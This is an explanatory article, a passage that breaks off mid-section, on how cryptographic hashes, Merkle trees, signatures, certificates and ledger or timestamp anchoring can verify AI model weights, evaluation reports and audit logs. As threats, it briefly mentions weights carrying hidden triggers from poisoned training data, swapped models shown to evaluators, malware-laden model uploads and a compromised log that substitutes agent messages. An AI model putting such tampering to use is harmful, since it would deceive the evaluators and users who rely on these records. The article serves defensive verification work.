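# Ledger-Anchored Hashes and Certificate-Based Signatures as Proof for AI Model Weights and Audit Logs

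## Hashes, signatures, certificates and public ledgers

Cryptographic hashing and digital signing are two ways to check a file. A hash function turns a file into a short string, its digest, which changes if anyone alters the file. A signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key, and a certificate ties that key to a name. Software publishers have used both methods for decades. AI developers now apply them to model weights and to their records of training, testing and use. Some also put digests on a public ledger, an append-only record that anyone can read.

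Suppose a company wants to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers in December 2026. The Chinese developer Z.ai released the model in June with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained network. The company gets its copy from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 shortly after its release. Before relying on CAISI's assessment, the company wants to know whether its files are unaltered, whether Z.ai released them, and whether they are the files CAISI tested.

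A model's name does not identify its exact files. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran a compressed version that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16. The 8-bit and 16-bit versions are both called GLM-5.2, but their files differ, and the report gives no digest of the files CAISI used. The name DeepSeek V4 Pro is similarly ambiguous. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, while NVIDIA documents a separately versioned DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. Files can also change while the name stays the same. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found that an uploader had altered two already published models to help launch hidden malware.

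### The records at issue

Released weights are only one of the things that outsiders may need to check. They are large, and Forkast reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a download of about 1.56 terabytes. They are also opaque, so a user cannot find tampering by reading the file. Google called models "an uninspectable collection of weights" when it announced a tool for signing them.

Training records document the data, code and settings a developer used to make a model, and the intermediate versions saved during training. Many developers who release weights disclose little of this. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes an exception, a language model whose makers released the weights, data, recipe, evaluations and the full graph of pretraining computations in a form others can verify.

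Audit logs are running records of what an AI system did in use, such as the messages it sent, the tools it invoked and the approvals people gave it. Evaluation reports describe how a tester examined a model and what the tester found. Testers can publish an evaluation before the developer releases the files that readers will later want to judge by it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot put the model's weights on Hugging Face. UK AISI planned to test the model again once the weights were public.

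### Hash functions

A hash function takes a message of any length and returns a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the input gives a digest that looks unrelated to the original. The company can therefore check its copy of GLM-5.2 by computing the digest and comparing it with a reference digest. It still needs a source for the reference digest and a reason to trust it.

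There are far more possible files than digests, so some different files must share a digest. A hash function's security depends on how hard it is to find such files. NIST's *Hash Functions* sets out three properties that an approved function should have.

Preimage resistance means that nobody who has only a digest can feasibly find an input that produces it. This matters when a developer publishes a document's digest before the document itself. The protection covers only inputs that are hard to guess. If the hidden document is only the word "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which matches.

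Second-preimage resistance means that, given a particular file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest. An attacker would have to break this property to get a company that checks digests to accept an altered GLM-5.2.

Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. The attacker chooses both inputs, which makes the task easier than when one is fixed. A dishonest developer who could find collisions might prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, give the harmless one to the evaluator and release the harmful one.

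Collisions are easier to find than preimages because any two inputs with the same digest will do. Among *q* different inputs there are about *q*²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of sharing a SHA-256 digest, so a match becomes likely once *q* reaches roughly 2¹²⁸. NIST accordingly rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions and 256 bits against preimages, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The rating for second preimages falls slightly as the file gets longer. It is 256 − *L*, where *L* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. For a single 1.56-terabyte file, *L* is about 34.5, which leaves about 221 bits. All of these figures are far beyond what any computer can search. The older function SHA-1 has less than 80 bits of strength against collisions, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

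### Merkle trees

A release usually contains many files, and a log may contain millions of entries. A Merkle tree lets one digest stand for all of them while still allowing anyone to check a single entry. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an exact construction. For four files *f₁* to *f₄* it works as follows, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end:

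```
                 r = H(1 ‖ p ‖ q)
                /                \
     p = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)      q = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)
       /         \            /         \
  a = H(0‖f₁)  b = H(0‖f₂)  c = H(0‖f₃)  d = H(0‖f₄)
```

The digest at the top, *r*, is the root. Changing any of the files changes the root.

Suppose someone holds only *f₃* and the root, and wants to confirm that *f₃* belongs to the release. The publisher sends an inclusion proof, which here is two digests, *d* and *p*. The checker hashes *f₃* to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *q*, and combines *p* with *q*. If the result equals *r*, the file is under that root. The checker never needs the other three files. The saving grows with the tree. For a million entries, an inclusion proof takes at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

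The leading 0 and 1 (each a single byte in the real construction) prevent a forgery. Without them, the root would be the hash of *p* and *q* joined together, so a cheat could present that joined string as a file. It would hash to the correct root even though no such file was ever in the release.

### Signatures and certificates

A hash function uses no secret, so anyone who replaces a model file on a website can compute the new file's digest and, if the old digest is on the same page, replace that too. A digital signature scheme adds a secret. In key generation, the signer's software produces a linked pair of keys, a private key that the signer keeps and a public key for everyone else. In signing, the software hashes the message and combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. In verification, anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check whether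 the signature is valid. A scheme is secure if nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

The RSA scheme, reduced to toy size, shows how the keys fit together. The signer picks the primes 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 together with the exponent 3. The private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To sign a message whose digest is 2, the signer raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 29. The verifier raises 29 to the 3rd power, giving 24,389, and again keeps the remainder after division by 33. It is 2, the digest, so the signature is valid. (Real RSA also pads the digest in a prescribed way before signing.)

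Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the private exponent, so real keys use enormous numbers. The size needed changes over time. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November 2026 that AI agents working with cryptographers had reduced the resources needed to forge signatures under old 1024-bit keys, while keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. Newer schemes rest on different mathematical problems, which are also under attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised an immediate move to quantum-resistant cryptography, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces to unpublished findings at OpenAI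 and Anthropic.

A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner. The usual remedy is a certificate, a statement by an organisation called a certificate authority that a given public key belongs to a given name. The authority checks the applicant's claim to the name, then signs the statement with its private key. To check the signature, a verifier needs the authority's public key, which may come in a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up a chain. The chain has to end at a trust anchor, a key that the verifier's software already accepts. Web browsers check such a chain whenever someone opens a secure website, where the name in the certificate is the site's domain. The authorities, the certificates and the rules for revoking them make up a public key infrastructure, or PKI.

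In the company's case, Z.ai would sign the GLM-5.2 files and supply a certificate binding its key to the name "Z.ai". The company would check the signature against the key, and then the certificate against the chain. Some signatures have no certificate authority behind them. The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) accepts bare key pairs and self-signed certificates, as well as Sigstore, a set of tools that ties a signature to an existing online identity. Only the key holder vouches for the name in a self-signed certificate, so the verifier needs another source to check it.

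### Blockchains and transparency logs

Whoever delivers a digest or certificate to the verifier may swap it, backdate it or later deny having published it. A public ledger makes this harder because many people can read the same entries and compare them over time. There are two main kinds of public ledger.

A blockchain is a ledger that many parties keep together, each with its own copy. Entries are added in blocks, and each block contains the digest of the one before it, so changing an old entry would change every digest that follows. The parties need a consensus rule to decide who adds the next block and which chain counts when two compete. In Bitcoin, participants race to find a block whose digest falls below a set target, and they accept the chain that took the most work to build. To rewrite an old block, an attacker would have to redo that work and overtake the chain everyone else is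 extending. In Ethereum, participants put down deposits and vote on blocks, and they can lose money for casting conflicting votes. Under either rule, the newest blocks are less settled than older ones. Permissioned ledgers, which only approved members may write to, rest on different assumptions about whom to trust, as Brömme (2026) points out in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a proposal for recording the actions of AI agents.

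A transparency log has a single known operator, who arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root each time the tree grows. Outsiders can check that the operator has only added entries. Say the log held the four entries above, with root *r*, and has since grown to seven. The new root is H(1 ‖ *r* ‖ *s*), where *s* is the digest covering the three new entries. The operator publishes *s*, so anyone who kept *r* can compute this hash and compare it with the signed root. The two will differ if the operator changed any of the first four entries.

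Laurie and colleagues designed their log for website certificates because certificate authorities sometimes issue one to the wrong party. The log lets a domain's owner watch for certificates the owner never requested, though it does not prevent them from being issued. A known gap in the design is equivocation, in which the operator maintains two trees, each growing correctly, and shows them to different people. Because of this gap, Laurie and colleagues say that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. Later designs add witnesses, independent parties who countersign a root after checking that the log has only grown.

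### What a reader may want proved

The company began with three questions about GLM-5.2. Across the four kinds of record, someone may want proof of six separate things, and any of them can fail while others hold.

*Integrity* means that the bytes in hand are identical to some reference bytes. The 8-bit and 16-bit versions of GLM-5.2 don't meet this condition when compared with each other, however similarly they behave, and neither does a file that someone has saved again in another format. A perfect copy of a malicious reference does meet it. CAISI repeated two benchmarks and got the scores that Z.ai had reported, which is good evidence that CAISI had set the model up properly. It is much weaker evidence that the bytes matched, because a copy altered to misbehave only on a rare phrase could score the same.

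*Existence by a time* means that certain bytes existed no later than a given moment. It does not establish how long they had existed. A document that existed by July 8 may have been a day old or ten years old on that date, and the events it describes may have happened at any time before then.

*Origin* means that a particular named party vouched for the bytes. That party need not have created them, since a company can vouch for a model it copied from someone else. The more common worry is that a stranger will falsely use a well-known name. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that one of the most popular fake copies of the Qwen2 model contained no neural network. Other writers often use the word "provenance" here and tend to mean more by it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*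 (2026) uses it both for which model a file contains and for what people have changed in the model since release.

*One shared version* means that everyone who looks up the same record gets the same bytes. A publisher could send clean weights to the evaluator and altered weights to a few chosen customers, and vouch for both. Each recipient would hold an undamaged file from the right source, and none could discover the difference alone.

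*Completeness* means that a record contains everything it is supposed to contain. To judge this, a reader needs to know from another source what should be there. In UK AISI and CAISI's tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one attempt out of ten. A log of only that attempt could be entirely genuine and still badly mislead a reader about the model's reliability. Audit logs can also lose information before there is any record to protect. Brömme describes a compromised logging system that drops the real message between two agents and stores a harmless substitute.

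*Truth of content* means that the record's contents are correct. A benchmark score may be wrong because the grader made mistakes or the tester misconfigured the model, and a score that is correct under one setup can mislead readers who assume another. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower when the testers left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies. To settle which figure better describes the model, someone has to examine how CAISI ran the test or rerun it.

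## What a dated hash on a public ledger proves

Anchoring a file means recording its digest on a public ledger so that others can later date the file. This proves that the file existed by the time the digest was recorded. Anyone can also check whether a later copy has changed by comparing its digest with the anchored one. Anchoring doesn't prove where the file came from. The idea is older than blockchains, and the early version shows why it works.

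### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, began with a service that receives a document's digest, adds the date and time, and signs the result. The client never reveals the document and the service has nothing to store. But a dishonest service could sign any date it liked. Haber and Stornetta's remedy was to link each certificate to the one before it. The *n*th certificate is

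```
C(n) = ( n, t(n), id(n), y(n), L(n) )
L(n) = ( t(n-1), id(n-1), y(n-1), H(L(n-1)) )
```

where *t* is the time, *id* is the client's number, *y* is the digest the client sent in, and H is a hash function. The service also tells each client who came next. Someone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, which must contain the disputed digest, and then ask the client after that. To backdate a document, the service would have to get its digest into certificates that other people already hold. To postdate one, it would need digests from requests that have not yet arrived. The only fraud left is to invent a chain of certificates long enough to outlast the challenger's patience.

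Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed combining many hashes in a Merkle tree and publishing only the root, for example in a newspaper that libraries keep on microfilm. Bitcoin's founding paper cites this work. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with Surety's latest hash in the *New York Times*.

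### Anchoring a file with OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps, a free tool created by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, uses Bitcoin in place of the newspaper. Suppose an evaluator has finished a report on GLM-5.2 and wants to prove later that the report existed today.

1. The evaluator's software hashes the report. The report itself never leaves the evaluator's computer.
2. The software appends 16 random bytes to the digest and hashes the result, so that the servers cannot connect what they receive with the report.
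3. It sends this new digest to a public server, which gathers everything that arrives within one second into a Merkle tree. The server passes the root to a calendar, a second server that promises to get each root into Bitcoin and to keep the records.
4. About a second after starting, the evaluator has a small proof file. It is incomplete, because it leads only as far as the calendar.
5. The calendar combines many roots under a single one and places that in a Bitcoin transaction. A miner (a participant who competes to add blocks) includes the transaction in a block. Each block starts with an 80-byte header, which contains the Merkle root of all the block's transactions.
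6. The evaluator's software fetches the rest of the path from the calendar and adds it to the proof file.

The finished proof is a list of operations that each add given bytes before or after the current value, or hash it. To verify the report years later, someone hashes it, applies the operations in order, and checks that the result equals the Merkle root in the header of the stated block. One of Todd's sample proofs leads from a file containing "Hello World!" to block 358,391, dated 28 May 2015. The verifier needs the file, the proof and the Bitcoin block headers, and does not have to contact the calendar.

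Batching lets one transaction timestamp any number of files. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reported that Todd had anchored all of the archive's 750 million files. Batching also adds a delay. Fassbender (2026), in *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services*, recorded waits of 6, 44 and 113 minutes for three batches in August 2026. Fassbender's company, Umarise, runs an anchoring service, and the document is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not an adopted standard.

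### The exact conclusion

A successful check supports only the claim that these bytes existed before a miner produced the block at height *H* (its position in the chain). Miners repeatedly hash the header while searching for a valid block, so the Merkle root in the header must exist before the block does. That root depends on every value beneath it, including the report's digest. Nobody could have written a different report afterwards to fit the digest without breaking the hash function's second-preimage resistance.

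The date shows only the latest time at which someone could have made the file. Fassbender also says the proof doesn't show who made the file or whether a log is complete. Hashing a false record gives an equally good proof that the record existed by that date.

An upper bound is most useful when nobody had a reason to cheat before that date. Haber and Stornetta imagine a company that stamps all of its documents every day. A few later turn out to be incriminating, but by the time anyone knows which ones to alter, the originals have already been stamped. Todd gives the example of a break-in at a data centre. If the operators know when it happened, they can rule out every record with an earlier timestamp and examine the rest.

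The same proof is weak evidence when the person offering it could have foreseen the dispute. Todd considers a worker who wants to prove what a colleague wrote in a chat last year. A timestamp on the chat log helps only if the worker could not have known, when stamping it, which words would matter. Otherwise, the worker could have stamped two conflicting logs and later presented only the convenient one.

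### Adding a lower bound

According to Bayer and colleagues, proving that a document existed before some moment requires its maker to cause an event that others can observe, and proving that it was made after some moment requires including something nobody could have predicted. The hash of the newest Bitcoin block works well as the unpredictable part because it is public and nobody knows it in advance. If the evaluator's report contains the hash of one block and the evaluator then anchors the report in a later block, the finished file must date from between the two.

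This lower bound applies only to the finished file, because anyone can paste today's block hash at the top of a report written last year, and the new file will pass the same test. Haber and Stornetta concede that if any time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating. It is also evidence against forward-dating when stamping is part of making the document. Their example is a telephone switch that will not connect a call until it has linking data from the previous call.

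An AI evaluator could get a similar effect by using a fresh block hash as the seed for the model's random choices. Anyone able to reproduce the run could then check that the answers depend on the hash. Printing the hash on the cover page would not show how old the answers are, because it could be added to existing answers.

### Block times and reversed blocks

A block's position in the chain is exact, but its clock time is not. The miner who produces the block can choose any time within two limits. The time must be later than the median of the previous eleven blocks' times, and other participants reject a block dated more than about two hours ahead of their own clocks. Fassbender notes that block 156114 is dated about two hours before its parent.

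A block dated too early could make a file look older than it is. Blocks arrive about every ten minutes, so the median timestamp of the last eleven is usually about an hour old, and a single dishonest miner can backdate a block by roughly that much. A block dated too late still gives a valid upper bound on when the file was created, though a more cautious one.

Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, proposed a safer reading. The verifier takes the latest time declared in any of *N* consecutive blocks, starting with the one that holds the commitment, and adds two hours to allow for honest mistakes such as badly set clocks. The result is wrong only if dishonest miners made all *N* blocks. Todd put the chance of that at *q*ᴺ, where *q* is the fraction of mining power they control. The chance is about 1 in 16,000 for *q* = 0.2 and *N* = 6, and about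 1 in 1,000 for *q* = 0.5 and *N* = 10.

Tom Harding, replying on the same mailing list, objected that the formula covers only *N* dishonest blocks in a row, while attackers could also work on a rival branch of the chain until they had *N* blocks there. Todd agreed that the formula assumes attackers won't waste money on losing branches, but pointed out that a verifier who follows the chain with the most work would never accept a losing branch. Todd considers the situation hopeless if dishonest miners hold more than half of the mining power, because they can exclude honest blocks and advance the declared time by only a second per block.

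A proof that leads to a recent block can also stop working. Two miners sometimes extend the chain at about the same moment, and the network later drops one of the branches, along with its blocks. The damage is usually small, because the transaction normally enters a later block and the owner can get a new proof with a slightly later date. Fassbender's rule is to wait until the chain holds the committed block and at least five after it, which takes about an hour. The chance of a reversal shrinks with each new block but never reaches zero.

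In practice, the evaluator can rely on the anchor to establish the day but not the minute. The order of anchors does not establish the order of events either, because, as Brömme points out, fees, batching and network delays all affect which of two digests reaches the chain first.

### The same proof from a timestamp authority

Proving that a file existed by a certain date doesn't require a blockchain. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the internet standard known as RFC 3161, uses signed timestamps, which is where Haber and Stornetta started. The evaluator sends a digest of the report to a timestamp authority. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs all three with a key it reserves for timestamping, and returns the result, called a token. To verify the token, someone hashes the report, compares the digest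 with the one in the token, and checks the authority's signature and certificate.

The token supports the same conclusion as the Bitcoin proof, that these bytes existed no later than a stated time, but it is faster and more precise. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better. A token can also state its margin of error, which gives the earliest and latest times at which the authority could have made it. Neither time shows how long the report had existed before then.

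An authority that lies, or a thief who steals its key, can sign any date. Adams and colleagues say that after a theft, nobody can trust a token signed with that key unless other evidence, such as the authority's records, shows that it is genuine. They suggest getting tokens from two authorities as a precaution. If an authority closes in an orderly way and revokes its certificate, its old tokens stay valid as long as it records a harmless reason for the revocation. If it records no reason, they all become invalid.

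| | Linked certificates with a published root | Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps | RFC 3161 authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a false early date takes | A service and its later clients acting together, or altered newspapers | One miner for about an hour; most of the mining power for much more | A dishonest authority or a stolen key |
| Precision | The gap between requests or publications | Hours | About a second |
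| What the verifier needs besides the file | Other clients' certificates, or the path to a printed root | The proof and checked block headers | The token, the certificate chain and revocation records |

Bitcoin anchoring removes the need to trust anyone, as its supporters often say, only if the verifier checks the chain independently, usually by running Bitcoin software that validates every block. Someone who looks up the header on a website trusts the website. Fassbender admits that Umarise's own public checking tool does this, and that under the proposal's rules it should therefore report "unverifiable" instead of "valid". The older of the company's two systems, which made most of its existing anchors, marks proofs as anchored without first comparing them with a block header. Neither problem damages the proofs, which anyone with a Bitcoin node can check. An outside developer, Tiago Pinto,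 checked one in August 2026.

Both methods depend on the hash function, and a timestamp may have to last longer than the function does. Bayer and colleagues propose that, before the old method fails, the owner use a newer one to stamp the document and its old certificate together. Their paper corrects an earlier suggestion by Haber and Stornetta to stamp only the certificate. Once people can find collisions in the old function, an old certificate could fit two documents, and a new stamp on the certificate alone would not show which one it was issued for.

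An evaluator can get both a token and an anchor for the same digest, which gives precision to the second and protection against a stolen key. The law may treat the two differently, even though they prove the same fact.

### Copies, guesses and lost files

Anyone who has a file or its digest can anchor it. If Z.ai never anchored GLM-5.2, a stranger who downloaded the weights in June, or just copied their digest from a web page, could hold the oldest anchor, and the proof would be valid. With OpenTimestamps, the calendar server sends the Bitcoin transaction, so the ledger does not record who submitted each digest. RFC 3161 goes further and forbids timestamping authorities from naming the requester in the token.

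An anchor from before the public release is slightly stronger evidence, because someone must have had the bytes, or at least their digest, by then. That person could be the developer, an employee, a testing partner or a thief. Proof files can also be copied, so presenting one doesn't identify who made it.

Z.ai could anchor the digest of a short statement containing its name and the digest of the weights. A rival who copied the statement's digest would gain nothing, because the statement names Z.ai. But a rival who had the weights could write and anchor a competing statement. Todd gives a similar warning about land registries, where a timestamp on a deed does not stop the owner from selling the same land twice.

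A second limit is that a hash does not hide a value with few possibilities, such as "pass" or "fail". Suppose the evaluator wants to commit to a benchmark score now and reveal it next month. If the score is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the evaluator publishes its SHA-256 digest, anyone can find the score by hashing all 101 possibilities. If the evaluator instead hashes the score together with 16 secret random bytes, a guesser faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities for each score. The evaluator must keep the random bytes, because nobody can check the score later without them.

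The random bytes that OpenTimestamps adds do not solve this problem, because the proof file contains them alongside the original digest. Someone who sees only the ledger learns nothing, but anyone who gets the proof file can try all 101 scores. An evaluator who plans to share the proof before the score therefore needs to put separate random bytes in the document. RFC 3161 tokens have the same weakness because they contain the plain digest, which also shows when two tokens are for the same file. Model weights are far too large to guess, but someone with a leaked copy could use a published digest to confirm that it is genuine.

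The last limit is that a timestamp is useful only if its owner keeps both the file and the proof. Haber and Stornetta's rule is that a timestamp fails if its owner cannot produce the document behind it, and the document must match bit for bit. A developer who anchors 16-bit weights and keeps only the 8-bit version therefore cannot use the timestamp, and keeping the exact file takes a lot of storage for a model the size of Kimi K3. Pinto had only a digest when checking the Umarise proof, so the check established that some file with that digest existed by the date of the block, but not which file. Losing the proof is just as serious, because the calendar does not keep the random bytes or the first steps of the path.

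### PK-PoMLO: adding ownership to an anchor

In *PK-PoMLO*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2026) try to prove who owns a model by combining a dated digest with a watermark, a pattern hidden in the model. The owner signs a message that includes the model's digest and shortens the signature to 128 bits, which become the watermark. The owner then trains the model a little further until one of its internal layers carries the watermark, and records the signature and public key on Ethereum. To test a claim, a verifier finds the ledger entry and checks the signature. If the dispute continues, someone runs chosen inputs through the model and uses a matrix to read 128 bits from the layer's activity. The claim succeeds if no more than a set share of the bits, such as 20%, are wrong.

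The attraction is that a watermark can in principle survive changes that alter a file's digest, such as conversion from 16 to 8 bits. Park and colleagues tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and used an Ethereum test network. The marked model was about 96% accurate, much like the unmarked one, and the recovered mark had fewer than 1% of its bits wrong. They also asked how often a stranger's mark would pass by luck. Each bit of a random mark has an even chance of matching, so the probability of at most 25 wrong bits out of 128 is

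```
sum over k from 0 to 25 of  C(128, k) / 2^128  ≈  1 in a trillion
```

where C(128, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits are wrong. A simulation with a million random keys gave results in line with this.

A thief who copies the model can sign a new message, train a second mark into the model and register it. If both marks can then be read, the older ledger entry decides the dispute, so the thief wins if the real developer registered later. Park and colleagues did not test whether a second mark or further training would erase the first.

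The mark is also easy to imitate, although they argue that only the holder of the private key can produce it. The signature is public once it is on the ledger, and anyone can cut it down to the same 128 bits. In the prototype, they derived the mark from the public key, so it was public from the start. A stranger could therefore try to plant a developer's mark in a model the developer never made.

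Another gap is that the ledger entry omits the matrix. In the method that Park and colleagues build on, each bit depends on whether one column of the matrix gives a positive or negative result, so reversing the signs in a column flips its bit. A claimant who could choose the matrix afterwards could read any desired mark out of any model. Recording the matrix's digest in the same ledger entry would prevent this.

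The mark is derived from the signature, so the owner has to sign the model before marking it. The signed digest and its date therefore belong to the unmarked version, and the owner would have to anchor the released weights separately to date them.

PK-PoMLO extends a plain anchor with the key used to make the claim, but nothing in the system connects that key to a company or a person.

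## What a certificate-based signature proves, and for how long

A certificate supplies the link that PK-PoMLO lacks, because a certificate authority has checked who holds the key. But the verifier has to trust the authority, the key holder's security and the signature algorithm, any of which can fail years after the signing.

### Checking a signature

Suppose Z.ai had signed GLM-5.2 at release. A company downloading the model would get the model files, a manifest (a list of every file and its digest), a signature on the manifest, and two certificates, one for Z.ai's key and one for the authority that issued the first certificate. The company's software would then make seven checks.

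1. *Digest.* The software hashes every file, compares the results with the manifest, and hashes the manifest itself.
2. *Signature.* It checks the signature against the manifest's digest, using the public key in Z.ai's certificate. A failure means that someone changed the manifest after signing or that a different key made the signature.
3. *Chain.* It follows the chain of certificates up to the trust anchor, or root. A root certificate carries only its own signature, so, as Sotirov and Stevens (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, explain, the verifier has to trust it for its own sake. Every certificate above Z.ai's must also have a flag that allows its holder to issue certificates. Without that rule, Z.ai could issue one in anybody's name.
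4. *Name.* The certificate has to name the party the company expects. Names are less distinctive than they look. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a new company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got a genuine certificate in the same name as the well-known payments company.
5. *Purpose.* A certificate can list permitted uses, such as securing a website or signing software. A website's certificate should not pass as a software publisher's.
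6. *Dates.* Each certificate has a start date and an expiry date.
7. *Revocation.* Authorities publish signed lists of the certificates they have withdrawn, or answer queries about a single one. If the software can't reach the authority, it must either reject a file that may be good or accept one that may be bad. Many programs accept it.

The internet standard RFC 5280 sets out most of these rules. The sixth check is difficult because its result depends on which date the software compares with the certificate. If the software uses today's date, every signature fails the check once its certificate expires, but using the date of signing requires a reliable source for that date.

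### The exact conclusion

If all seven checks pass, the company can conclude that someone able to use the private key bound to the name "Z.ai" signed these exact bytes. This assumes that the authority checked the name properly and that nobody can forge signatures under the algorithm.

A signature does not prove that the signer created the file or that the organisation meant to release it. Build systems often sign files automatically, without anyone checking them. An employee acting alone can get a valid signature this way, and so can an intruder who submits a file to the signing server without copying the key.

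A signature does not show that weights are safe. Z.ai could sign weights that contain a hidden trigger, either knowingly or because someone had tampered with its training data. The company could use the signature to hold Z.ai responsible, but not to find the trigger.

### DigiNotar

The chain check cannot detect that an authority has issued a certificate to the wrong person. On 10 July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a certificate covering google.com and its subdomains. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google certificate and did not tell the public about the break-in.

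In late August a user in Iran saw a warning in Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites were allowed to use. By then, someone had used the certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. Investigators eventually counted 531 false certificates.

The false Google certificate would have passed the usual chain, name and date checks, and Chrome caught it only through an additional check. An authority can only revoke certificates it knows about, and DigiNotar could not list everything it had issued because the intruder had deleted records. Browser makers therefore removed DigiNotar's root from their software. That also disabled its legitimate certificates, and many Dutch government agencies had to replace theirs. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

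Google was not a DigiNotar customer. By default, a verifier is exposed to a failure at any authority on its list of roots, whichever one the real signer chose. The company could reduce this risk by accepting signatures on GLM-5.2 only from an authority, or a key, that Z.ai had announced in advance. But if that authority later failed and the company removed its root, genuine old signatures would fail along with the false ones.

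### Stolen keys and false dates

A signature often comes with a signing time, but the signer's software fills it in, and anyone who steals the key can enter whatever date they like. A signature alone therefore doesn't prove when it was made.

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's systems and soon leaked two of the company's code-signing keys, along with their certificates. Within days, researchers found malware carrying NVIDIA signatures, including tools for stealing passwords and controlling computers remotely. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them, because Microsoft had made an exception for old certificates so that old hardware would keep working.

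That exception depended on a cut-off date, 29 July 2015. In July 2023 Cisco's Talos security group reported that attackers were signing malicious drivers with old leaked certificates and using freely available tools to backdate the signatures to before the cut-off.

Revoking a stolen key's certificate does not by itself protect against backdated signatures. The revoking authority can state the date from which it suspects the key was compromised, but a verifier that accepts signatures with earlier claimed dates will also accept those the thief has backdated. A verifier that rejects every signature made with the key will also reject every genuine release signed with it.

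An independent timestamp helps separate signatures made before the signing key was stolen from those made afterward. If Z.ai gets an RFC 3161 token or a Bitcoin anchor for its signature on the day of release, anyone can later confirm that the signature predates the theft. The timestamp has to cover the signature, not just the model. Otherwise, a thief could take a harmful file that a stranger anchored years ago, sign it with the stolen key, and present the old anchor as proof of when it was signed.

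Owners often discover late that a signing key was stolen, so a timestamp helps only if it predates the earliest plausible theft. DigiNotar's intruder had been in its systems for about a month before anyone noticed. A dishonest signer can also exploit this uncertainty to disown an embarrassing release by claiming that someone else had the key. That excuse is much weaker if the signature was timestamped five years before the reported theft.

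Sigstore issues certificates that last only minutes, and the signer discards the key after signing, so there is very little for a thief to steal.

### How close attackers are to current RSA keys

Even a key that nobody steals becomes less secure as methods of attack improve. An RSA key is safe only while nobody can factor its public number. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, set a record by factoring RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. The previous record, RSA-250, dated from 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set that earlier record, estimated that RSA-260 would take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents helped Lu, according to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU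 a AI agenti*.

Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke the record again. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of an 896-bit number and credits Anthropic's model Claude with helping to find them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where one GPU-year is one GPU running for a year.

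Neither record involved a new mathematical method. Both used the general number field sieve, the fastest known way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers of this kind. For a number *N*, the work grows roughly as

```
exp( 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) )
```

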